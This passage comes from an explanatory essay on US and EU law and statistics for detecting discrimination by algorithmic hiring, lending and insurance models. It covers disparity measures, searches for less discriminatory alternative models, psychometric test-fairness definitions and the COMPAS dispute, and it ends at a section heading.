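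The law has also produced few audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer with a poor ratio has an incentive to decide that its tool isn't covered. The researchers called the result "null compliance" because an outsider can't distinguish an employer that ignores the law from one that has no covered tool.

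The state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years, which is unsurprising because rejected candidates rarely know what software assessed them.

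Colorado took a different approach to insurance in a 2021 law that forbids insurers to use outside data or algorithms in ways that discriminate unfairly. In 2023 the state's insurance regulator drafted a test for life insurers, who would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses and then compare approval rates. The draft called for further investigation only if a gap was both statistically significant and at least five percentage points. These conditions sensibly screen out tiny gaps in huge samples and large gaps in tiny samples that may be due to chance. But all three examples in the table would pass, including the one in which women are refused twice as often. The draft also let insurers adjust for factors such as age and tobacco use before comparing groups, and European researchers have had to consider which adjustments are fair.

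### Particular disadvantage in the EU

EU law has no four-fifths rule. Indirect discrimination under the Race Equality Directive requires that a practice "would put" people of a racial or ethnic origin at a "particular disadvantage". Because of the word "would", a claimant does not always need statistics. In the CHEZ case about the electricity meters, the Court of Justice held that the disadvantage does not have to be especially serious.

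Earlier sex discrimination cases set a vaguer and probably higher bar, under which a rule had to affect "considerably" more women than men. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court considered a British law under which employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4 percent of men and 68.9 percent of women met this condition, a ratio of 0.89, which would pass the four-fifths rule. The Court thought that these figures did not seem to show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for a long time. The House of Lords later decided that this gap had persisted long enough, but accepted the government's justification for the law.

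Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell reviewed such cases in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021) and found that judges often relied on intuition and used statistics inconsistently. They proposed that companies produce a standard set of figures, called conditional demographic disparity, for courts to interpret. They wanted these figures to inform judges' decisions rather than replace the judges with a threshold.

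The method starts from the make-up of the people refused and the people approved. If a group makes up a larger share of the refused than of the approved, there is a disparity. The "conditional" part repeats this comparison among people who are alike in some legitimate respect, such as having similar qualifications. For group $a$, among people with the same value $r$ of the chosen condition, the disparity is

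$$\text{DD}_r = \Pr(A = a \mid \text{refused}, R = r) - \Pr(A = a \mid \text{approved}, R = r)$$

A positive number means the group does worse. Amazon, which added the measure to its machine-learning software, averages the results across categories, weighting each category by the number of people in it.

Unlike the four-fifths rule, this measure responds strongly when refusals are rare. In the fraud example, women make up 67 percent of the people refused and 49 percent of those approved, a disparity of 17 points when calculated from the unrounded percentages. In the example with 10,000 men and 10,000 women, the disparity is only two points.

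The condition matters even more. The lender in the earlier example had 600 male and 400 female applicants, and approved 360 of the men and 200 of the women. Suppose 300 of the men and 100 of the women have higher incomes, and the lender approves 80 percent of higher-income applicants and 40 percent of the rest, regardless of sex.

| Applicants | Women's share of the approved | Women's share of the refused |
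|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36% | 45% |
| Higher income | 25% | 25% |
| Lower income | 50% | 50% |

The disparity disappears among people with similar incomes. A lender would take this as proof that its model treats women fairly, but a claimant would reply that her complaint is about the lender's reliance on income.

The main objection to the measure is that choosing a condition means deciding that a difference is legitimate, which the company has to prove in a discrimination case. If the auditor adjusts for income from the start, there is no disparity left to justify, so the company wins on that point without proving anything. In the extreme case, an auditor could compare only people with similar scores. Any lender that applies one threshold to everyone would then show almost no disparity, even if it took 20 points off every woman's score.

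The German department store in *Bilka* (1986) excluded most part-time workers from its pension scheme. The Court of Justice held that the exclusion would be unlawful if it affected far more women than men and the store could not justify it. The relevant comparison was therefore between all the women and all the men on the staff. Comparing them separately among full-time and part-time workers would have shown hardly any disparity, because full-timers of both sexes qualified and most part-timers of either sex did not.

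Comparing refusal rates without any conditions can also hide discrimination. If the women who apply are better qualified overall, a court might never notice that a company refuses them more often than equally qualified men. Wachter and colleagues accept that choosing conditions is a legal and political decision and leave it to courts and legislators. It seems best to publish the unadjusted disparity first, followed by the disparity after each proposed adjustment. A judge can then see how much of the company's defence depends on income and ask for evidence that using income is justified.

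### The law in December 2026

Whether a gap has legal consequences in the United States now depends heavily on what the decision is about. Regulation B used to include an "effects test" for credit, based on *Griggs*. Its commentary gave the example of a minimum income for an overdraft. This might exclude more women than men, but would probably be lawful if income was demonstrably related to creditworthiness. The CFPB removed the test, effective 21 July 2026. When it proposed this in 2025, it argued that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act lacks the effects language that courts had relied on under other laws. Congress has not changed the Act, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether it covers disparate impact, so a court could still disagree with the CFPB.

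Mortgage lenders can still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans as well as renting. Tenants in Massachusetts sued SafeRent under the act, alleging that its screening scores disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers, and the company settled. HUD plans to remove its own disparate impact rules, but this would not change the statute.

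A 2025 executive order told federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact, and the EEOC stopped pursuing such cases in employment. The EEOC also took down its 2023 guidance encouraging employers to test AI tools for adverse impact, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But Title VII still allows private lawsuits over disparate impact. In 2024 a federal judge let a jobseeker pursue such a claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers.

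Federal agencies are rescinding the Uniform Guidelines. OPM (2026), the federal government's personnel office, removed them from its hiring rules after the Justice Department called them unlawful in a June opinion. The Department of Labor's *Rescission of Executive Order 11246 Implementing Regulations* (2026), which took effect on 26 October, covers the part of its regulations that contained its copy of the guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to issue a final rule in November 2026 rescinding its own version, effective in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the rescission has gone to the White House for review. On the EEOC's timetable, the four-fifths rule will remain in its regulations for at least a few more weeks.

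Removing the rule would have a limited effect, because it never bound courts and New York City's impact ratio is in the city's own rules. Several states also have their own laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating, even if they didn't intend it. In 2025, Massachusetts reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. The state alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average loan default rate at each applicant's college.

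The EEOC also plans to drop the requirement for employers to keep records that let people analyse hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. This proposal is less prominent but could have a larger effect on testing, because if an employer stopped collecting this information, rejected applicants would have no selection rates to compare. National Law Review advises employers to keep the records anyway, since they may need them to defend a lawsuit.

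## Justification and less discriminatory alternatives

Even a large gap in selection rates can be lawful in the United States if the company can justify its model and nobody can identify a suitable, less discriminatory alternative. An auditor can test part of the justification on the model itself, by checking whether its scores predict what the company says they predict. To test whether a suitable alternative was available, someone has to compare the model with others, which they must build or infer the properties of, and decide how much accuracy, money and effort the company should have given up to get one.

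### What a company has to justify

Title VII's requirement of business necessity has counterparts in other laws. HUD's housing rules require a practice to be necessary for a substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interest. Before the change to Regulation B, credit regulators asked for a legitimate business need. Black, Koepke and colleagues point out in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) that all these standards refer to need or necessity.

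Judges have disagreed about how literally to take those words. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court asked only whether a practice served the employer's legitimate goals "in a significant way". Congress rejected that decision two years later. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court was much stricter. Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far fewer women than men could do. The court held that the employer had to show that this cut-off reflected the minimum ability needed to do the job successfully.

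Each reading leads to a different test. Suppose an employer's model scores applicants from 0 to 100 and the employer interviews anyone with 70 or more. On the lenient reading, the employer could defend the model by showing that people with higher scores tend to do better at the job. On the strict reading, it would also have to justify the cutoff of 70 by showing that people who score in the 60s mostly can't do the job. An employer that has never hired anyone below 70 can't show this from its own records.

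The Uniform Guidelines, best known for the four-fifths rule, also explain how employers should validate a selection test, which includes a reasonable search for alternatives. Agencies are rescinding the Guidelines after the Justice Department's June 2026 opinion. But Title VII still contains the phrase "business necessity", so courts will have to keep interpreting it with less official guidance on what evidence is enough.

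### Who has to look, and at what cost

Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show there was no acceptable alternative with less racial impact. In 1975 the Supreme Court instead said that the plaintiff could show an alternative after the employer had proved its test was job-related. *Wards Cove* made it harder for plaintiffs to do so, and in response Congress in 1991 restored the law on alternatives "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before that decision. This left the law largely unsettled, because by that date the Court had decided only a handful of disparate impact cases, and none of them clearly defined what counted as an alternative.

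Black and colleagues want companies to search for less discriminatory models themselves. They argue that, because of model multiplicity, an equally accurate model with a smaller gap will almost always exist, and that a model should not count as necessary if its developer could have found a better one with reasonable effort. Developers already train many versions of a model and compare them for accuracy, so they could compare the gaps at the same time. Under this proposal, a company would have to show that it searched reasonably before using the model, and a claimant could still present an alternative the company had missed.

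In 2013, HUD put the burden of proving a less discriminatory alternative on claimants, reasoning that neither side would then have to prove a negative. This is a good reason not to make companies prove that no alternative exists, but a weaker reason not to make them search for one, because a company can prove that it looked.

The law is also vague about cost. The *Lorillard* court accepted that an alternative might add some administrative expense. In two car-loan cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB suggested alternatives that would have cost the lenders some interest revenue. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2026) quotes two statements by HUD that point in different directions. In 2020 HUD stressed that companies need not accept "materially greater costs" or other material burdens. In 2023 it wrote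 that an alternative does not fail "simply because there will be some amount of increased cost". Both statements are about adopting an alternative and don't address how much a company should spend looking for one.

### A definition that data alone cannot settle

Laufer and colleagues define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that we can reasonably project to be at least as accurate as the original, with a significantly smaller difference in selection rates. They prove that a simpler definition, based on measured values instead of projected ones, would not work.

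Suppose a lender trained its model on 10,000 past borrowers and then used it on 2,000 new applicants, approving more men than women. A claimant could propose a rule that approves every past borrower who repaid, refuses every past borrower who defaulted, and approves all 2,000 new applicants. This rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and approves men and women at the same rate on the new data. Anyone can write such a rule as long as no two people have identical data, but it would be useless for any later applicant.

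A judge would reject this absurd rule, but ordinary machine learning can do something similar less obviously. A nearest-neighbour model, which predicts that each person will do what the most similar past borrower did, is also perfectly accurate on the data used to build it. Laufer and colleagues conclude that no clear line separates the absurd rule from normal models.

Developers usually check that a model hasn't just memorised its training data by testing it on records they kept out of training. Laufer and colleagues argue that no such records are left by the time of a trial. If the claimant's model is of the same type as the company's, a court can still reasonably compare their measured results. If the claimant offers a huge neural network to replace a simple formula, the court has to judge whether the network would do as well on new people, because a complex model is more likely to have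 memorised its data. A court could also order the company to set aside fresh records for an independent expert, although the court might have to wait years to learn which borrowers repaid.

The parties will also disagree about which data to use. Suppose a lender arbitrarily picked one of two models that looked equally good before launch, and a year later the records show that the other would have had a smaller gap between groups. A court deciding whether the lender did something wrong should use only what the lender could have known at the time, but it should consider the new records when deciding which model the lender should use from now on. Laufer and colleagues leave courts to resolve this tension. Under Title VII, an employer is at fault for refusing to adopt an alternative, which gives some support to judging the employer by what it knew.

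### When a gap is unavoidable

A lender might argue that a gap in approval rates is an unavoidable result of accurate prediction. If 60 percent of men and 40 percent of women would repay, a perfect model approves them at those rates. Laufer and colleagues calculate how good a model has to be before this argument works.

They measure a model's usefulness as

$$U = \text{TPR} - \lambda \, \text{FPR}$$

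where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of people who would repay whom the model approves, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would default whom it approves. The number $\lambda$ sets how much approving defaulters counts against the model. Call the group with the higher repayment rate group 1. An equally useful model with no gap exists exactly when the original model's usefulness is at most

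$$U^{*} = 1 - \min\left(\frac{n_1}{n_+}, \frac{\lambda n_2}{n_-}\right)(b_1 - b_2)$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the sizes of the groups, $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the groups' repayment rates.

If 500 men and 500 women have the repayment rates above, 300 men and 200 women would repay, so $n_+$ and $n_-$ are both 500. With $\lambda$ set to 1, the threshold is 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 0.8. The table shows where the number comes from.

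| Rule | Men approved | Women approved | TPR | FPR | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve exactly those who would repay | 300 | 200 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Also approve 100 women who would default | 300 | 300 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Instead, refuse 100 men who would repay | 200 | 200 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

Closing the gap lowers a perfect model's score by 0.2 either way. Any model that scores 0.8 or less therefore has an alternative that is at least as useful and approves men and women at the same rate. In this example, a score of 0.8 means that the model classifies 90 percent of people correctly. For a model with a higher score, an alternative can still close part of the gap. At 0.9, for instance, the smallest possible gap is 10 points, not 20.

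The threshold is even higher if the group with the lower repayment rate is small. With 900 men and 100 women, it is about 0.95, because the lender can close the gap by approving just 20 more women. Laufer and colleagues think few real models are accurate enough for the limit to matter.

However, the theorem doesn't give lenders a usable model. The rules in the table choose people by whether they would repay, which a lender can't know in advance, and by sex, which Regulation B forbids it to consider. In practice, a lender has only the facts on the application form, which may not be enough to build an equally useful model without a gap. So the theorem refutes a lender's claim that its gap is mathematically inevitable, but it doesn't prove that the lender could have built a better model with its own data.

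### Searching for a better model

Even with perfect information about how often each kind of applicant repays, finding the best alternative can be very hard. If applicants fall into 50 types, each with identical data, and the lender can approve or refuse each type, there are about a quadrillion possible models. Laufer and colleagues prove that deciding whether a model exists that is as useful as the current one but has a smaller gap is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. Their proof builds on the problem of whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target.

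The difficulty mostly disappears if a near-best answer is enough. Laufer and colleagues show that a program that ignores tiny differences between models can get as close to the smallest possible gap as the lender likes in a reasonable time. If the law counts only alternatives that improve on the current model by some minimum amount, a lender that gets within that amount of the best has no such alternative left to adopt. Laufer and colleagues' result also assumes perfect information, though other researchers have developed practical methods for many types of model.

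The simplest practical search is to train the same kind of model many times with small random changes and keep the one with the smallest gap. Laufer and colleagues tried this on two public datasets, picking the best of up to 100 models on one set of records and checking it on another. On census data about income, the chosen decision tree had a gap about 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average candidate. For random forests, which combine many trees, the gap was at most one point smaller, but the chosen models were also slightly more useful. On a much smaller German credit dataset, where the gap was already tiny, the search made no significant difference.

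Among the random forests that differed only in their random seed, the model chosen by the search had the smallest gap on the new records only 30 percent of the time. So a lender that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later proves less discriminatory. Black and colleagues suggest that a rejected model might be evidence against the company. That seems fair if the company had good reason to think the model was better when it rejected it, but not if this became clear only afterwards, because then companies would be safest if they never searched.

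Hays and colleagues address a related worry, that a search could go on forever. In their approach, the company decides how much it would pay to narrow the gap by one point, and stops when the expected improvement from training another model is no longer worth the cost.

It can't know the expected improvement, but it can calculate an upper limit. If $u$ is the smallest gap found after $t$ models, another model can't narrow it by more than $u$. The chance that the next model beats the best so far is at most

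$$\bar{p}_t = 1 - \left(\frac{t-1}{\delta} + 1\right)^{-1/(t-1)}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the limit is wrong, such as 5 percent. The expected improvement is therefore at most $u \times \bar{p}_t$. The limit holds however long the search continues, so the company can check it after every model and stop whenever it likes.

Suppose a lender will train another model only if it expects to narrow the gap by at least a tenth of a point. If its best model so far has a gap of one point, it can stop after 70 models. If the best gap is five points, it needs about 450, because the method allows for the possibility that the next improvement will remove the whole gap. If the lender can assume that very good models are no more common than slightly worse ones, the number falls to about 205.

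In tests on public data about income, employment and mortgages, Hays and colleagues found that the actual benefit of training more models fell much sooner. After about 60 models, each new one narrowed the gap by hundredths of a percent on average, and in several cases fewer than ten models were enough. The whole experiment, with about four million models, would have cost roughly $165 in rented computing. But these were small models trained on samples of 3,000 people. A bank with millions of records would pay more for each model and would probably see less variation between them.

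The certificate covers only the training procedure that the company chose to repeat. A lender could retrain one poor design 500 times, prove that training it again was pointless, and never try a different design. An auditor should therefore ask what the company varied. In *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025) recommend comparing different families of models before tuning any one of them, which they think even organisations with few resources can do. Black and colleagues would also look at what the model predicts. They cite research on choosing tax returns to audit, in which switching from predicting whether there was fraud to predicting how much money an audit would recover reduced disparate impact without requiring new data.

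### When the claimant has little data

As long as claimants bear the burden of proof, they need evidence they can afford to produce. If a rejected applicant asks for the company's model and training data, the company will probably say that both are trade secrets. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes that claimants show a better model exists without building it.

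The method estimates a curve that shows the best performance possible at each size of gap. If the company's model is well above the curve, a model with the same gap could make better predictions. To estimate the curve, the claimant trains a set of small models on a sample of the company's data, penalising unequal outcomes more heavily in some than in others. The claimant then fits a formula to the best results and uses it to predict where the curve would be for a model as large as the company's. Besides samples of the training and test data, the claimant needs only the size of the company's model and the amount of data used to train it.

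The formula has seven unknown constants, so Cen and colleagues say that as few as seven small models could be enough. That seems optimistic, because seven results would leave none to check the fit, and their own demonstration used 100 different penalties with three runs of each. The demonstration also used only synthetic data, and several curves fitted the results. The method assumes that a larger model improves predictions by the same amount at every size of gap, which may not be true of a real hiring system. Cen and colleagues admit that a court might not accept the result as proof of an alternative, but suggest that it could still help persuade a judge to order the company to share more data.

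Another problem in credit is that nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose a model refuses everyone who has changed jobs recently, and a claimant thinks most of them would have been good borrowers. The lender's records can't settle this if it never lent to any of them. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), a preliminary draft from October, Liu, Molinari and Velez work out what can still be proved when some outcomes are missing.

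One of their methods makes no assumption about why some people got loans. It treats each missing outcome as if the current model had been right. Suppose a lender's model recommends refusing 1,000 applicants with identical data, but loan officers overrule it for 700 of them, of whom 560 repay and 140 default. The method assumes that the other 300 would all have defaulted. Approving all 1,000 would then have been right 560 times and refusing them all 440 times, so the model's recommendation was worse whatever the 300 would really have done. If only 600 had received loans and 450 of them had repaid, approval would have been right 450 times and refusal 550 times, and the claimant could not use this method to show that the recommendation was worse.

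Liu and colleagues show that when the current model fails this kind of test, a single alternative is more accurate for both groups in every possible case, with a gap that is no wider. This does not strictly prove that the alternative discriminates less, since the gap could stay the same. But the lender could narrow the gap by giving up some of the extra accuracy, for example by approving a small random share of the people it would otherwise refuse.

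Another of their methods assumes that only the recorded facts and chance determined who got a loan. If a quarter of applicants of a certain type got loans, the method counts each of those borrowers four times, to stand in for the applicants of that type who didn't. This allows a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The assumption fails if loan officers relied on something they didn't record, such as how an interview went.

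Both methods work only if the lender has made some loans to every type of applicant. A lender that strictly follows its model's threshold has no loan outcomes for applicants below it, who are the people a claimant most wants to know about. The lender could get some of these outcomes by approving a few such applicants at random, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

### The Upstart dispute

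The best-documented search for less discriminatory alternatives at a real lender, described by Black and colleagues, ended in a disagreement about accuracy. Upstart, a financial technology company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model. The monitor found that the model approved significantly fewer Black applicants than white ones, then looked for alternatives by trying different combinations of inputs and adjusting the training settings.

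The monitor judged alternatives by Upstart's own measure of performance, which reflected how well the model predicted defaults and early repayments. Because any such measurement has a margin of error, the monitor reasoned that an alternative served the company's purpose just as well if its result fell within the margin around the original model's. Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty. The monitor found several less discriminatory alternatives that met this standard.

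Upstart refused to adopt this approach, saying it "would unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". The two sides never agreed. The work had taken almost two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

Upstart had a reasonable point that the monitor's method can treat two models as equally accurate when one is better. Suppose a lender tests two models on the same 10,000 past borrowers. The original is right about 8,000 of them and the alternative about 7,940. The margin of error on the original's result is plus or minus about 80 borrowers, so the monitor would treat the models as equal. But suppose the models disagree about only 200 borrowers, and the original is right about 130 of those. Chance would almost never produce such an uneven split, so the original is more accurate. Over a million loans, it would make about 6,000 fewer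 mistakes.

The margin also depends on how much data the lender has. Measured as a share of all borrowers, it would be a tenth as wide with a million past borrowers as with 10,000, so a lender with the larger dataset could reject alternatives that a smaller competitor would have to accept. It is hard to see why a larger lender should have a weaker duty to the applicants it refuses.

Even so, if any measurable loss of accuracy is enough to reject an alternative, a company with plenty of data can reject almost any alternative. Courts and regulators have described the standard as "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or merely serving the same purpose, but have not attached a number to any of these phrases. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) reports that some lenders consider alternatives within one or two percentage points of the current model's performance,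 while others use the current model's margin of error, as the monitor did. Other lenders accept an alternative that is less accurate than the current model if it beats an earlier version of their own system.

The comparison with an earlier version of the model seems the most convincing of these, because it relies on what the lender once found good enough. If a lender used a model last year that was correct for 79 percent of borrowers, it can't easily claim that 79.4 percent would be unworkable now. The lender could still reply that its competitors have improved since, and a court would have to decide how much that matters.

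The company also chooses how to measure its model's performance. Black and colleagues warn that a lender could demand that an alternative match its model on overall accuracy, mistaken approvals and several other figures at once. Each extra requirement leaves fewer models that qualify. Black and colleagues would therefore require the company to justify its choice of performance measure as part of its defence.

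### Consumer protection law

Some regulators and scholars have looked to the federal ban on unfair business practices as an alternative to the disparate impact rules. A practice is unfair if it causes consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used this rule against discrimination for the first time, in a case against Passport, a group of car dealerships. One commissioner dissented because the law the FTC relied on does not mention disparate impact. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau tried to do the same for financial services by changing its examination manual, but a federal court struck down the change in 2023, and the bureau dropped its appeal in 2025.

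Gillis and colleagues argue that unfairness is a separate test from disparate impact. Suppose a lender could narrow the gap between Black and white applicants from ten points to two, but the new model would classify three percent fewer borrowers correctly. Under a tolerance of one or two points of lost accuracy, the new model isn't an acceptable alternative, and the lender keeps its current one. Under the unfairness rule, a regulator could ask whether the harm to refused applicants outweighs what other customers gain from the current model's extra accuracy, such as lower interest rates. The lender's own profit would not count directly, because the benefits have to go to consumers or competition.

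The outcome depends heavily on which benefits count. Almost any model will pass if the lender can count everything its customers gain from automated lending, such as faster decisions and lower fees. If it can count only what they gain from using this model instead of a fairer one, the test becomes comparative again, and someone still has to find the fairer model. The law also doesn't specify how large an injury must be to count as substantial. Gillis and colleagues show with the German credit data that if the threshold were a 10-point gap for disparate impact and a 15-point gap for unfairness, a lender could face the first claim but escape the second.

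Federal agencies are currently unlikely to pursue such cases, but every state has a similar law, and nearly all of these laws let consumers sue. However, seven states exempt most lenders and 21 exempt insurance companies, so whether a refused borrower can sue under them depends partly on where the borrower lives.

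## Equal error rates or equally reliable scores

Companies often justify a model by showing that its scores predict repayment or job performance, but they have usually shown this only for all applicants combined. The model could still work less well for women or for Black applicants. Some people test for this by checking whether scores are equally reliable, so that 70 points means the same chance of success in every group. Others check for equal error rates, so that the model refuses the same share of good applicants in every group. If one group succeeds more often than another, a model generally cannot have both properties. Psychologists argued about this in the 1970s over written exams, and computer scientists had much the same argument after 2016 over software for criminal courts.

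### How psychologists defined a fair test

*50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the first mathematical definition of test bias to T. Anne Cleary, who worked for the Educational Testing Service, a large test maker. In 1966, two years after the Civil Rights Act, Cleary proposed using a single line to predict students' college grades from their test scores. Under her definition, the test is biased if the line consistently predicts grades that are too low or too high for one group. Cleary checked the SAT, a college entrance exam, at three colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

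Robert Thorndike and others objected that this definition ignored how often a test was wrong about each group. In 1971 Thorndike proposed that the number of people a test selects, divided by the number who would succeed, should be the same for every group.

An invented example shows how much these definitions differ. Suppose group B's average test score is one standard deviation below group A's, and its average grades are half a standard deviation lower. Within each group, the correlation between scores and grades is 0.5, so the same line predicts grades from scores in both groups and Cleary would find no bias. The college admits anyone who scores at least group A's average, and a student counts as successful if their grades are at least group A's average.

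| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 50% | 16% |
| Would succeed | 50% | 31% |
| Passes for every 100 people who would succeed | 100 | 51 |
| Of those who would succeed, share who pass | 67% | 32% |
| Of those who pass, share who would succeed | 67% | 61% |

The college is using the test unfairly by Thorndike's definition. The test also fails Nancy Cole's 1973 definition, which requires that people who would succeed have the same chance of passing in every group. Robert Linn described a definition based on the last row of the table, without endorsing it, and the test narrowly fails that too.

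If group B scored only half a standard deviation lower, 31 percent of its members would pass and 31 percent would succeed, which would satisfy Thorndike. But a single line would predict higher grades for group B than its members get, so Cleary would call the test biased.

Richard Darlington proved in 1971 that Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions agree only if the test predicts perfectly or the groups perform equally well. He also showed that the worse a test predicts performance, the larger the gap in scores Cleary's definition allows. If the correlation in the example were 0.25, a gap of two standard deviations would count as unbiased. Thorndike's definition falls between Cleary's and one closer to equal error rates, but Darlington doubted that psychologists would accept it as a compromise.

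United States regulators chose something close to Cleary's definition. Shapiro, Slutsky and Watt (1989) explain in *Minimizing Unnecessary Racial Differences in Occupational Testing* that, under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, a test is unfair if one group characteristically scores lower without a corresponding difference in job performance. This fits the employer's legal defence, which also depends on whether scores predict performance. But an employer can usually check this only for people it hired.

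The academic debate largely stopped after 1976. By then, many researchers thought that choosing a definition meant choosing between values, a choice they could not make with statistics. Melvin Novick and Nancy Petersen wanted institutions to decide openly how much weight to give to reducing disadvantage. Other researchers turned to individual exam questions, which were easier to study. Hutchinson and Mitchell also think the work had lost touch with the practical needs of law and politics. The lack of agreement on a definition seems the better explanation, because courts went on hearing cases about tests in the 1980s and could have used one that experts shared.

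### The Golden Rule settlement

In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and five people who had failed Illinois's exam for insurance agents sued ETS, which wrote the exam, and the state's insurance director. In a November 1984 settlement, ETS agreed that on each topic it would prefer questions that at least 40 percent of Black candidates and 40 percent of white candidates answered correctly, provided the two percentages differed by no more than 15 points. It would use the questions with the smallest differences first, and use other questions only when the preferred ones ran out.

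ETS's lawyer denied that this would remove bias, and called inferring bias from different results "an unwarranted inferential leap" (Toch, 1984, *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*). By 1985, legislators had introduced bills to adopt the procedure more widely (Education Week, 1985). ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, expressed regret about the settlement in a 1987 article, "'Golden Rule': Second Thoughts".

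The technical objection is that a gap in correct answers can come from the question or from differences in what candidates have had a chance to learn. Suppose 70 percent of white candidates and 40 percent of Black candidates have had good training. On one question, trained candidates of either race are right 90 percent of the time and untrained candidates 50 percent. Overall, 78 percent of white candidates and 66 percent of Black candidates answer correctly, a gap of 12 points. On another question, trained candidates of either race are right 75 percent of the time and untrained candidates 65 percent, so the gap is only three points. Neither question is biased, but the settlement would favour the second, which is worse at distinguishing candidates who know the subject from those who don't.

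*Implications of the Golden Rule Settlement for Test Construction* (1987) describes a trial of the procedure on SAT questions. The procedure was ineffective at detecting biased questions and risked making the test less reliable and less valid. Test makers now usually compare candidates of similar ability instead. They have a question reviewed if Black and white candidates with the same total score perform differently on it.

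Shapiro and colleagues, who had worked for Golden Rule on the case, reply that a total score is a poor measure to judge questions against if the whole test is biased. In their example, 80 of 100 questions are fair and 20 favour one group. The 20 biased questions will tend to correlate most strongly with the total score, so a test maker who keeps the most strongly correlated questions will keep the biased ones.

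They also report that the settlement worked. In 1985, 83 percent of white candidates and 59 percent of Black candidates passed the life insurance exam. By 1987, controlling for education, pass rates on the insurance exams had risen significantly for Black candidates and had not changed significantly for white candidates. This shows that the procedure can narrow a gap, but not that the questions it removed were biased. The procedure makes more sense as a search for less discriminatory alternatives. If two questions test the same knowledge equally well, there is no good reason to use the one with the larger gap, but someone has to check that both questions do so.

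### The ban on adjusting scores

In 1981 the United States Employment Service started ranking test takers only against members of their own racial or ethnic group. In the college example, a score half a standard deviation below group A's average would rank at the 31st percentile in group A and the 69th in group B. An employer who saw only the percentiles would treat two people with the same answers very differently.

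Congress banned this practice, known as race-norming, in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Employers may not adjust the scores of employment tests, use different cut-off scores or otherwise alter the results because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For employment tests, this rules out the simplest way to satisfy Thorndike's or Cole's criterion, which is to give each group its own cut-off score.

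It also stops employers from adjusting one group's scores to correct a test that is biased by Cleary's definition. If a test predicts worse job performance for Black applicants than they go on to achieve, an employer cannot add points to their scores, even though this would make the predictions more accurate. The employer has to change the test for everyone instead.

### COMPAS

The argument about definitions resumed in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, software that courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how reporters obtained defendants' scores from Broward County, Florida. They treated a score of 5 or more out of 10 as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend, then checked whether the defendant was arrested again within two years of being scored.

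| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom COMPAS had rated higher risk. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom it had rated low risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because its false positive rate was nearly twice as high for them as for white defendants.

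Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the positive predictive value in the last row. This is the share of people rated higher risk who were arrested again, and it was similar for both races. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, adds that other critics found COMPAS well calibrated, meaning that people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica replied to Northpointe that this was the view of the company's customers, mainly judges, and that things looked very different to defendants whom the software had wrongly classified.

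*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a flaw in the figures. ProPublica kept some people who reoffended despite having less than two years of data on them, but dropped similar people who did not reoffend. This raised the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The predictive values in the table are probably too high as a result, but the error rates that ProPublica had complained about hardly changed.

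### Why a model cannot have both

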